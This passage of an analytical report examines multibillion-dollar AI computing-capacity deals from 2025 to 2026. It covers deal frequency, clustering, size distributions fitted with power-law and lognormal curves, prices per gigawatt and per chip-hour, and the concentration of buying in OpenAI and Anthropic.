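Some agreements are large enough to matter but have no published price for the computing capacity.

| Date public | Buyer or user | Supplier or partner | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Nvidia | At least 10 GW |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 GW |
| October 2025 | Oracle | AMD | 50,000 chips at first |
| November 2025 | xAI | Humain | More than 0.5 GW at the first site |
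| November 2025 | Humain | Amazon | Up to 150,000 chips |
| November 2025 | Humain | AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | TeraWulf | About 0.4 GW, on a 20-year lease |

Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. TeraWulf is leasing Anthropic a campus in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

OpenAI's two 10 GW agreements are the most important omissions. At the price per gigawatt in Meta's deal with AMD, each would be worth about $100 billion. Both became public in autumn 2025, so including them at that price would make that period look even busier.

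### Deals per quarter and the gaps between them

The 23 priced deals fall into quarters as follows. Each column includes the larger deals to its right.

| Quarter | $10 billion or more | $50 billion or more | $100 billion or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2023 and 2024 | None found | None found | None found |
| Q1 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q3 2025 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Q4 2025 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
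| Q1 2026 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q2 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Q3 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q4 2026, to December 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 7 | 6 |

The same deals exceed $50 billion and $100 billion, except for Meta's purchase from AMD, which falls between the two thresholds. One of the six largest deals, OpenAI's enlarged contract with Amazon, is borderline because its $100 billion value comes from subtracting rounded figures.

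Many of the dates are known only to the month, so the gaps between deals are approximate.

| Threshold | Average gap | Longest gap between two deals | Time since the last deal, on December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 0.9 months | 5 months (March to August 2025) | 40 days |
| $50 billion | 1.2 months | 4 months (October 2025 to February 2026) | 229 days |
| $100 billion | 1.4 months | 4 months (October 2025 to February 2026) | 229 days |

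The average gap is misleading at the higher thresholds because it leaves out the seven and a half months since the last deal. There were six deals of at least $100 billion in the almost 15 months from September 2025 to December 5, 2026, or one every two and a half months.

The length of that quiet period also depends on how the Broadcom leases are dated. If they are dated to October 26, when their price became public, the last $100 billion deal was 40 days before December 5 rather than 229. Someone forecasting dollar announcements in real time would have used the October date, because no price was public on April 6. The total is six with either date.

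### When the rate rose, and how deals cluster

Very large deals became more frequent in August and September 2025. The record includes one deal from the first seven months of that year and ten from the last five. It includes 12 from the first 11 months of 2026, so the rate has stayed far above its earlier level but has not matched that of autumn 2025.

The busiest stretch was September to November 2025, when nine deals worth $10 billion or more became public, or 3 a month. The buyers in those nine deals were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and three of the deals were worth $100 billion or more. From July 1 to December 5, 2026, six deals became public, or about 1.2 a month. Anthropic was the buyer in all six, and none reached $50 billion.

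Part of that fall comes from the sources. Fierce Network's list ends in November 2025 and the latest Reuters edition used here is from April 2026, so the later rows depend heavily on coverage of Anthropic and its listing. A $15 billion contract between Microsoft and a neocloud, for example, could easily be missing from the second half of 2026. The lack of new OpenAI deals is better supported. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras add up to $730.4 billion, the same total as in AIStockWire's November ledger, and all of them are dated February or earlier in the table.

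Within these periods, deals were sometimes announced close together. There were four in October 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom, CoreWeave's enlarged agreement with Meta and Anthropic's agreement with Amazon were announced within 15 days, although the size of the CoreWeave deal is too uncertain for it to be counted. In August 2026, Anthropic's contracts with Volta, Nscale and Lambda became public within four weeks. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) linked the Lambda contract to a Texas site that the data centre company Hut 8 is developing.

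Random events also bunch together, so it's worth checking whether these do so more than chance would produce. If deals arrived independently at a steady rate, the variance of the monthly counts would be close to their mean. For August 2025 to November 2026 the counts are:

1, 3, 4, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0.

The number of deals per month has a mean of 1.38 and a variance of 1.45. Chance alone would give about the same variance, since it would be roughly equal to the mean. Moving AMD's agreement with Anthropic from July to August raises the variance to 1.85, a mild sign of clustering, but a result that depends this much on one uncertain date can't support a strong conclusion. There is still good reason to expect some clustering, because a laboratory that is short of capacity may sign with several suppliers at once. Anthropic's August contracts fit that explanation, but 16 months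 of data is too little to test it.

### How much of the rise is real?

More reporters cover AI infrastructure now than in 2019, and some 2026 deals became public only because companies were preparing to sell shares. Both would raise the count even if buyers signed no more contracts than before.

Known contracts at the $10 billion level went from one every three years to more than one a month, an increase far too large for closer press coverage to explain most of it. The $10 billion JEDI contract drew national attention, and several private contracts of that size a quarter would have been hard to keep out of the news.

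Anthropic's accounts provide better evidence, because they measure the same company in the same way on two dates and are unaffected by journalists' interest. Anthropic had promised suppliers at least $54.6 billion in purchases at the end of 2025, and about $265.6 billion by June 30, 2026. Leases it had signed but not started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. The first figure grew about fivefold and the second about sixfold in half a year. Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap, so the two figures should not be added together.

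The six deals in the table for the second half of 2026 total about $186 billion, compared with the roughly $245 billion of minimum obligations that Anthropic added after June. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because several of the six deals are listed at their maximum value, but they are close enough to suggest that the table captures most of Anthropic's buying in that period. Buying can therefore be very heavy even when deals are announced less often.

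The effect of stock market filings is easier to measure. Five of the 12 deals in 2026 would be missing or have no price without them:

- SpaceX's own listing documents gave the price of its May contract with Anthropic.
- Anthropic's prospectus, first as a confidential draft and then in public, revealed the two enlargements of that contract.
- The public prospectus gave the only dollar figures for the agreements with Broadcom and AMD.

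Removing those five leaves seven priced deals in 2026: three in the first quarter, one in the second, three in the third and none so far in the fourth. The 2025 count stays at 11. Including the filings therefore makes 2026 look busier relative to 2025 than ordinary announcements alone would. The filings may not keep coming at the same pace, because an initial public offering happens once, although a listed company must keep reporting its obligations.

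OpenAI has made no public filing, so any unannounced enlargements of its deals remain hidden. The same is true of many suppliers' other customers. When Oracle confirmed its Meta contract in October 2025, its co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said the company had signed $65 billion of new cloud infrastructure commitments in 30 days. Meta's contract accounts for $20 billion of that, and neither Fierce Network nor Reuters breaks down the remaining $45 billion by contract.

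### Deals between $1 billion and $10 billion

No list of these smaller deals is close to complete, but Fierce Network's entries for May to November 2025 are a usable sample. They include five deals in this range. Two are OpenAI's additions to its CoreWeave contract, in May and September. CoreWeave revealed its $6.3 billion agreement with Nvidia in September, and in October AMD announced work on two US government supercomputers with $1 billion in combined public and private funding. The fifth is Amazon's plan with Humain, worth more than $5 billion. The Nvidia agreement is a guarantee, which the counting rules exclude, and the Humain plan mixes infrastructure with services and training. Depending on whether those two count, the sample has three to five deals in seven months, or about 0.4 to 0.7 a month.

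That is almost certainly too low. The main table lists ten deals above $10 billion in the same seven months, and in most markets small contracts outnumber large ones. Since August 2025, there has been about one deal a month in the table between $10 billion and $100 billion. If deals between $1 billion and $10 billion are at least as common, one a month is a sensible lower estimate. A working range of one to three a month seems reasonable, but the upper end is a guess.

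These deals are easy to miss because trackers concentrate on famous buyers and very large numbers, and because companies often announce a partnership without a price. Securities filings also miss some of them. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's contract with Anthropic, which the press valued at $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the numerical tests for what a company must disclose about a customer or transaction are based on one year or one transaction, so a contract that runs for many years and starts slowly may not meet them at first.

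### Stricter and looser counts

The strict version of the count requires a party to the deal, or a filing, to confirm both the signing and the price. It drops six deals:

- Google's contract with Meta and Volta's with Anthropic, which rest on press reports.
- Meta's purchase from AMD, because the $60 billion comes from Reuters' list and is too large to fit within Meta's total on AIStockWire's ledger.
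- OpenAI's agreement with AMD, because the figure is a revenue forecast.
- Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Google, which has no exact price.
- Anthropic's purchase from AMD, which 정 describes as a plan to spend more than $20 billion.

It also merges the two SpaceX enlargements, since only the October filing documents them. Neither reaches the $50 billion threshold alone, but together they are worth about $75 billion.

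The loose version counts a deal when the press first reports talks, and it admits preliminary plans between named companies. The $20 billion contract between Oracle and Meta moves from October to September 2025, and nine events join the list:

- Oracle's $40 billion order of Nvidia chips, in May 2025.
- Tesla's $16.5 billion order for Samsung to manufacture its AI chips, in July 2025.
- Nvidia's plan to supply OpenAI and invest up to $100 billion in it, in September 2025.
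- Anthropic's $50 billion building plan, starting with the developer Fluidstack, in November 2025.
- CoreWeave's enlarged agreement with Meta, at the full $21 billion, in April 2026.
- The financing of about $36 billion for Anthropic's chip leases, in June 2026.
- Anthropic's talks with Nscale about a second $45 billion contract, in October 2026.
- Anthropic's estimate that it will buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's chips from 2028 to 2031, also in October.
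- The $14.9 billion increase in Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft, as a single event, in the fourth quarter of 2026.

Forkast also describes a preliminary $36 billion follow-on to the chip leases. It stays out because its date is unclear.

| Period | Strict | Main count | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3 2025 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Q4 2025 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
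| Q1 2026 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Q2 2026 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Q3 2026 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Q4 2026, to December 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total, $10 billion or more | 16 | 23 | 32 |
| Total, $50 billion or more | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Total, $100 billion or more | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The loose rule gives twice the strict total at the $10 billion threshold and 60% more at $100 billion. The choice of rule matters most for the latest quarter, which has one deal under the strict rule and four under the loose one. Three of those four are talks, an estimate, and an increase that may have come in smaller steps. So whether dealmaking slowed at the end of 2026 or continued at nearly its earlier pace depends mostly on whether such events are counted. The rise occurs in the second half of 2025 in all three versions of the count.

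## How have deal sizes changed, and how unequal are they?

On June 5, 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Google would pay it $920 million a month for computing from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30.4 billion over 33 months, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). The list of 23 deals above omits this contract. Including it raises the total to 24 and the count for the second quarter of 2026 from three to four. The contract also probably accounts for most of the $32 billion that AIStockWire's ledger leaves for buyers other than the four largest, so less of that amount could come from other deals missing from the list.

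When a company gave only a minimum, such as "more than $100 billion", the calculations below use that minimum. Google's October 2025 deal with Anthropic, worth "tens of billions", counts as $20 billion, the lowest amount that fits the phrase.

| Half-year | Deals | Median ($ billion) | Largest ($ billion) | Largest deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | OpenAI and CoreWeave |
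| Second half of 2025 | 10 | 25 | 300 | OpenAI and Oracle |
| First half of 2026 | 7 | 60 | 161 | Anthropic, Google and Broadcom |
| Second half of 2026, to December 5 | 6 | 35.5 | 45 | Anthropic and Nscale |

Deals became much larger in the second half of 2025, and there has been no steady trend since. The median more than doubled and then fell by about 40%, while the largest deal shrank twice in a row. The medians are sensitive to individual deals, and removing one from the first half of 2026 can leave that period's median as low as $52.5 billion or as high as $80 billion. The fall in the largest deal depends on the date assigned to the Broadcom leases. If they are dated to October instead of April, the largest deal of the latest half-year is $161 billion, although the median hardly changes.

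### Dollars per year

A contract's total can rise because the buyer pays more each year or pays for longer. Thirteen of the 24 deals have a usable length. The six-year length for Anthropic's Lambda contract comes from Parekh (2026), *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, which gives a single term for Anthropic's contracts with Lambda and Nscale. The two expansions of Anthropic's SpaceX contract appear as one because only their combined effect on the yearly fee is public.

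| Half-year | Contracts with a known length | Median length | Median per year ($ billion) | Largest per year ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 1 | 5 years | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3 | 5 years | 3.5 | 60 |
| First half of 2026 | 4 | 4 years | 13 | 32 |
| Second half of 2026, to December 5 | 4 | 6 years | 6.7 | 22 |

Buyers are mostly paying more per year rather than signing longer deals. The median length has stayed between four and six years, while the median yearly payment is almost three times what it was in early 2025. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the least reliable, because seven of the ten deals from that period have no published length, including OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft.

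Contracts with neoclouds allow a closer comparison because the suppliers are similar. OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave averaged $2.4 billion a year over five years. Microsoft's contract with Nebius came six months later and averaged $3.5 billion a year over five years. Anthropic's contract with Nscale averages $7.5 billion a year over six years. Its total value is 3.8 times that of the CoreWeave contract, and the extra year accounts for a factor of only 1.2. Some new contracts are smaller, such as Volta's, which is worth about $1.7 billion a year.

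A company's total commitments can grow much faster than its average yearly spending when the later total covers more years. Parekh notes that Anthropic told investors in late 2025 that it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029, or about $45 billion a year. The Information's later tally of $517 billion covers about a decade, which averages $52 billion a year. The total nearly tripled, but the simple yearly average rose by only 15%.

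But Anthropic won't spend the money evenly. According to EconoTimes, its November filing projected that $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion in obligations would come due before the end of 2030. That is roughly $106 billion a year, followed by about $30 billion a year until 2045. The filing covers more than server rental, so it isn't directly comparable with the $180 billion plan. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Anthropic has increased its yearly spending and also committed for longer.

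### Gigawatts

Capacity gives a view of size that doesn't depend on price. The next table includes the deals without a published price.

| Half-year | Deals with a published capacity | Median (GW) | Largest (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2025 | 6 | 3.5 | 10 (OpenAI with Nvidia, and with Broadcom) |
| First half of 2026 | 4 | 4.3 | 6 (Meta with AMD) |
| Second half of 2026, to December 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 (Anthropic with AMD) |

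Deals have not grown in gigawatts either; their capacity has declined, partly because the kind of deal has changed. Every agreement of 6 GW or more is with a chip company, and chip companies tend to announce everything they hope to deliver over several years. Deals in the latest half-year include a 0.4 GW building lease and Nscale's 0.46 GW cloud contract, both for particular sites.

For many announcements, dividing the dollars by the gigawatts doesn't give a price. Anthropic's deal with Amazon works out at $2 billion per gigawatt per year ($100 billion ÷ 5 GW ÷ 10 years), an eighth of Nscale's rate, but Amazon's actual price is higher. The $100 billion is a minimum and the 5 GW is a maximum that Amazon would reach only gradually, so the two figures don't describe the same amount of computing.

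### What a gigawatt costs to rent

The best evidence on prices comes from contracts that cover a known amount of working capacity. Cape Fear Advisors compared several in October 2026, using suppliers' disclosures. The table shows the firm's figures converted to billions of dollars per gigawatt per year, along with estimates for chips and buildings.

| What the buyer rents | Length of commitment | $ billion per GW per year |
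| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished computing | Three to six months | About 40 |
| Finished computing | About three years | 20 to 25 |
| Finished computing | Five years or more | 9.7 to 18.7 |
| Chips only | Five years | 5.8 to 9.2 |
| Building only | 20 years | 1.3 to 1.8 |

The first three rows come from disclosed rates or from contract values divided by capacity. Microsoft pays the lowest five-year price and Nvidia the highest, both to IREN, a bitcoin miner that now also rents out AI computers.

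The low end of the range for chips comes from IREN, which spent $5.8 billion on servers for 200 megawatts. That is $29 billion per gigawatt, or $5.8 billion per gigawatt a year over five years, before interest. The high end comes from Anthropic's $161 billion of five-year Broadcom leases. Spread over the 3.5 GW in the April announcement, they come to $9.2 billion per gigawatt a year, though that figure is too high if some of the leases cover other chips.

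Cape Fear Advisors puts IREN's cost of constructing the building at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt. A developer that borrowed this amount at 7% to 9% interest and repaid it over 20 years would need $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion a year in rent per gigawatt to cover the payments. Land, maintenance and profit would raise the rent.

Chips therefore cost about twice as much as the building, and that cost has to be recovered in a quarter of the time. A company that rents out finished computing must cover both, pay for electricity and staff, and bear the risk of idle machines. At the same interest rates, IREN's chips and building would cost about $8.4 billion to $9.2 billion per gigawatt per year. Microsoft's price of $9.7 billion leaves little for the other expenses.

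Suppliers charge higher rates for short contracts because they may have to find another customer before they have recovered the cost of the chips. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said a gigawatt cost about $50 billion to build and assumed it could earn $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors found that rate of revenue only in CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months. It also warns that the contracts it compared differ in their dates, chips and buyers' credit, so length doesn't explain the whole price gap.

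Most of these prices are per gigawatt of computing equipment, while Huang meant the power of the whole site. IREN's sites draw 1.6 times as much power as their computers, so Microsoft's price of $9.7 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment is equivalent to about $6.1 billion per gigawatt of site power.

### Two prices for one chip-hour

Two deals from 2026 cover similar numbers of chips at very different prices. Google's contract with SpaceX covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, is renting about 100,000 chips in Oracle's South-East Asian data centres for about $7 billion over five years, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026).

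A chip-hour is one chip for one hour. An average month has 730 hours and a year has 8,760.

- Google and SpaceX: $920 million ÷ (110,000 chips × 730 hours) ≈ $11.46 per chip-hour.
- Tencent and Oracle: $7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour.

Google pays about seven times as much, partly because it has committed to much less. After December 31, 2026, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to PYMNTS's *Google Agrees to Pay SpaceX $920 Million Monthly for AI Compute*. If either did so at the first opportunity, Google would pay about $5.5 billion at the full monthly rate rather than $30 billion. In Cape Fear Advisors' comparison, computing costs 2.1 to 4.1 times as much on commitments of a few months as on five-year contracts. Even if the shorter commitment made Google's price 4.1 times as high, Google would still be paying 1.7 times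 as much for other reasons.

Tencent's payment terms explain very little of the rest. Tencent is paying about 30% upfront, so Oracle needs to borrow less. At 9% interest, the same deal with equal yearly payments would cost about $1.74 per chip-hour, only 14 cents more.

The chips probably matter more. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, notes that neither company has named the model Tencent is renting. Downing puts the price 43% below the usual rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Tencent may be renting older or less powerful chips, while Google's fee also covers ordinary processors, memory and other parts.

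SpaceX's contract with Anthropic supports this explanation. It has the same 90-day exit, but Cape Fear Advisors calculated its original price at $5.27 per chip-hour, less than half of Google's. Two contracts signed with the same supplier within weeks of each other can therefore differ in price by a factor of two for reasons other than the notice period. The number of chips is a poor guide to a deal's value unless the chip model and the length of the commitment are also public.

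### How unequal the deals are

The 24 deals add up to about $1.51 trillion. The five largest account for 60% of that and the smallest twelve for 16%. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft make up 36% of the total. They also make up 35% of AIStockWire's $1.57 trillion total, so the concentration doesn't come from an unusual selection of deals.

| Size | Number of the 24 deals | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
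| $20 billion or more | 19 | 79% |
| $50 billion or more | 7 | 29% |
| $100 billion or more | 6 | 25% |

The first row is sensitive to rounding. Four deals are listed at exactly $20 billion, and without them the share falls to 63%. There is also an odd gap, with no deals between $60 billion and $100 billion.

The average deal is worth $63 billion, but the median is $35.5 billion. The average is a poor guide to the size of the next deal because a few very large deals make up most of the total. A forecaster needs a probability distribution over deal sizes.

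### Two curves for deal sizes

Statisticians often use a power law or a lognormal distribution for quantities this unequal. In a power law, each doubling of the size threshold removes the same fraction of the remaining deals. If 60% of deals above $10 billion also exceed $20 billion, then 60% of those above $500 billion exceed $1 trillion. Very large deals are rare under a power law, but there is no size beyond which they become practically impossible.

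In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. This happens when many independent factors multiply together, and a contract's value is a product of the number of chips, the price per chip and the number of years. A lognormal can look like a power law over a limited range, but eventually each doubling of the size threshold removes a larger fraction of the remaining cases than the previous doubling did.

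The exponent α sets how quickly a power law falls. The share of deals of at least x is (x/x_min)^−α, where x_min is the smallest size included. A low α means that very large deals are relatively common. The estimate is

α = n ÷ Σ ln(x/x_min),

where n is the number of deals, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the result for every deal. With x_min at $10 billion, the $300 billion Oracle contract contributes ln(30) = 3.40, and a $10 billion deal contributes zero.

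| Deals | Number | Sum of ln(x/10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion, $250 billion and $161 billion | 3 | 9.40 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 6.91 |
| $30 billion to $60 billion | 9 | 12.27 |
| $20 billion | 4 | 2.77 |
| Below $20 billion | 5 | 1.06 |
| Total | 24 | 32.41 |

So α = 24 ÷ 32.41 ≈ 0.74. The standard error is α/√n, or 0.74 ÷ 4.90 ≈ 0.15, which gives an approximate 95% range of 0.44 to 1.04. That range is too narrow because the formula assumes the deals are independent, but many of them share a buyer.

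*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) is the standard reference on such fits. Its exponent is larger than α by one because it is defined on the density rather than on the share of deals above a threshold. By that definition, the estimate here is 1.74, below the range of 2 to 3 that the paper describes as typical. When α is below 1, as it is here, the power law has an infinite average, so the average of past deals would never stabilize, however many deals there were. Buyers have limited money, so the power law must stop holding above some deal size.

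### Why 24 deals cannot settle the question

Clauset and colleagues test a power law by measuring the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. They then draw many artificial samples from that curve and count how often the gap is at least as large. They reject the power law if this happens in 10% of samples or fewer. For these deals the largest gap is 19 percentage points, because the curve predicts that 40% of deals are below $20 billion and 21% of the recorded deals are. Standard tables for the equivalent test put the result very close to the 10% cutoff.

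Clauset and colleagues also recommend comparing the power law directly with alternatives, by calculating how probable the recorded sizes would be under each curve. The lognormal does better here, with a log-likelihood about 2.0 higher. But the p-value is about 0.21, so the lead could easily be luck, and Clauset and colleagues treat any p-value above 0.1 as inconclusive.

| Share of deals at least this large | Record | Power law | Lognormal |
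| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | 79% | 60% | 71% |
| $50 billion | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| $100 billion | 25% | 18% | 16% |
| $300 billion | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| $1 trillion | 0% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

The curves nearly agree at $100 billion, where the record has six deals, but differ by a factor of about twelve at $1 trillion, where it has none. A forecast about trillion-dollar deals therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

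A few more months of deals won't be enough to show which distribution deal sizes follow. Clauset and colleagues tested their method on artificial data from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. With 100 or fewer observations, the test typically couldn't rule out a power law for any of the three. They suggest at least about 50 observations to estimate the exponent reliably, and telling the distributions apart takes more.

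Seven of the 24 deals are valued at exactly $20 billion or $100 billion, mostly because a company or journalist rounded the number or gave only a minimum. The largest gap in the test is right beside one of these clusters, so it may reflect how people report deals more than the deals' true sizes.

"Up to" values also affect the exponent, α. If buyers end up paying half of every headline value, the five deals below $20 billion would drop out of the sample, and the other 19 would give an α of 1.05 instead of 0.74. With that exponent, about 1.3% of comparable future deals would have headline values above $1 trillion, down from 3.3%. If only the largest deals fall short of their maximum, the tail of actual payments would be even thinner.

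### What limits the largest deal

The first limit on deal size is the buyer's revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, down from about twice its revenue a year earlier. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall due in the year after September 30. To keep computing and infrastructure costs at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $129 billion in revenue that year, roughly double the $65 billion annual rate that Parekh gave in September. OpenAI is more stretched on this measure. Its Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, more than the annualised revenue of nearly $50 billion that OpenAI reported to investors for the end of September.

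Investors can cover a gap for a while. Anthropic's public offering raised about $81.3 billion, as Patience noted, but that would cover little more than one year of its obligations.

By the same arithmetic, a trillion-dollar contract over ten years would cost $100 billion a year. If the supplier received 41% of a laboratory's computing budget, which is about Oracle's share of OpenAI's contract value, the whole budget would be about $244 billion a year. If that budget were 55% of revenue, the laboratory would need about $440 billion in annual revenue. This revenue requirement is a reason to trust the lognormal's 0.3% more than the power law's 3.3% for the near future, although fast revenue growth would weaken that reason.

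Suppliers' ability to borrow limits the size of their deals, because they have to build before the buyer pays most of the rent. At Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 5 GW deal requires $250 billion of construction and equipment. Patience put the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds at around 15%, while Cape Fear Advisors found that IREN borrowed at about 7.1% for its Microsoft contract. On a five-year loan for $29 billion of chips, the higher rate adds about $1.6 billion a year to repayments. Nvidia has helped neoclouds borrow, but it said in November that its support would be "disciplined and selective". Dina notes that even Oracle has had negative free cash flow for several quarters. The largest contracts will therefore probably remain with the few suppliers that can raise hundreds of billions of dollars.

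Chip supply has not yet capped the leading labs' purchases, because they can still take a larger share of chip production. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Once they use most of it, their purchases can grow only about as fast as total production.

Power and construction mainly limit how fast a supplier can deliver. By August 2026, bitcoin miners had built only about a quarter of the capacity in their $114 billion of AI and similar leases, even though their sites already had electricity connected (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases*). OpenAI plans to grow from 1.9 GW of compute in 2025 to 30 GW by 2030, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. That means adding about 5.6 GW a year from all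 its suppliers, so one 10 GW agreement would take up nearly two years of the expansion.

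## Who buys from whom, and who carries the risk?

Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, when it became Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner". Microsoft had a similar tie to OpenAI and invested about $13 billion in it over several rounds. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes Microsoft and OpenAI as one bloc in those years, and Anthropic, Amazon and Google as the other.

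By late 2026 the two laboratories were buying from at least a dozen companies. One deal marks each step in the change.

| Date | Kind of supplier | Deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | One main cloud partner | Amazon's first investment in Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Neocloud | CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Chip maker | AMD's 6 GW agreement with OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Several hyperscalers at once | Amazon's contract with OpenAI |
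| November 2025 | Bitcoin miner turned cloud company | IREN's contract with Microsoft |
| May 2026 | Rival laboratory | SpaceX's contract with Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Site developer | SB Energy's lease to OpenAI |

OpenAI signed with CoreWeave eight months before it signed with Amazon. The Information noted that by the time of the Amazon deal, OpenAI had arrangements with all three big cloud companies as well as Oracle and CoreWeave. On the day of that deal, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity from IREN and Lambda, and Cipher Mining agreed to supply Amazon with capacity. The big cloud companies were probably short of capacity themselves and turned to companies that already had sites with power.

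SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that SpaceX is an unusual supplier because it develops language models that compete with Claude. Google also develops competing models, and Forlini notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about depending on competitors for compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", and they can learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Anthropic reduces the risk with software that moves work between four makes of chip. It has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites and run the buildings. Forlini puts the rent under its five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest, though some of that may overlap with the Broadcom leases already listed.

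### Two buyers and what they do to a base rate

OpenAI is the buyer for 47% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts on AIStockWire's November ledger, and Anthropic for 43%. Microsoft and Meta each buy a little over 4%. Economists sometimes measure concentration by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares, which here gives 2.5, so the market is about as concentrated as one with two or three equal buyers. Sales are less concentrated, but Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon still account for 54% of the total. Buying is similarly concentrated among the 24 deals of $10 billion or more, where OpenAI and Anthropic signed 18 deals that make up 90% of the value.

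The Anthropic half of AIStockWire's ledger agrees well with the company's filings. According to Sean, the amended prospectus of November 2 commits Anthropic to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, which leaves $165.5 billion beyond those three, close to the $161 billion of Broadcom leases. It lists another $218 billion as partly cancellable, close to the $216.8 billion total of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda, Volta and CoreWeave. These close matches don't prove that the ledger contains exactly those contracts, but they make a large error unlikely.

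Even the figures in filings change quickly. Zinner reported that Anthropic's minimum with Google was about $114.5 billion in the October prospectus. In a filing a week later, it was $6.8 billion higher, which accounts for the whole rise in the three-company minimum between the two filings.

The largest OpenAI rows have weaker support because suppliers' filings and company announcements give fewer of the contract terms. Microsoft announced the $250 billion commitment, and The Information described it as being on top of what OpenAI had already promised to spend. The $300 billion for Oracle is a round figure that first appeared in the press. Company announcements support Amazon's original $38 billion and the $100 billion over eight years that Amazon and OpenAI added in February 2026. Together, these two amounts match Amazon's combined total minus Anthropic's minimum.

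From August 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic signed 11 deals of $10 billion or more, OpenAI signed six, and all other buyers combined signed six. A base rate for deals of this size is therefore largely a forecast of two companies' purchasing plans.

| Buyer | Deals in 16 months | Rate per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 11 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.38 |
| All others | 6 | 0.38 |
| Total | 23 | 1.44 |

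If Anthropic stopped signing deals, the total rate would fall by almost half, to 0.75 a month. OpenAI has announced no priced deal of that size since February 2026, which shows that a buyer can stop announcing them. Estimating a rate for each buyer and adding the rates is therefore better than treating the 23 cases as independent.

The two buyers aren't independent, even if they have separate rates, because investors and suppliers react to news about either one. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that had circulated among investors. The figures differed because OpenAI leaves out sales through cloud partners, while Anthropic includes them. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Broadcom's 5%. Cape Fear Advisors caution that the record shows only the order of events, but such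 a broad fall suggests that investors see these suppliers as exposed to the same customer.

That exposure also appears in suppliers' remaining performance obligations, which are signed contract revenue they have not yet earned. Anthropic and OpenAI make up about half of this roughly $2 trillion backlog at the big cloud companies, according to Telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*, which relays a report by The Information. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business. If all of OpenAI's $138 billion were also included in Amazon's backlog, the two would account for 43%.

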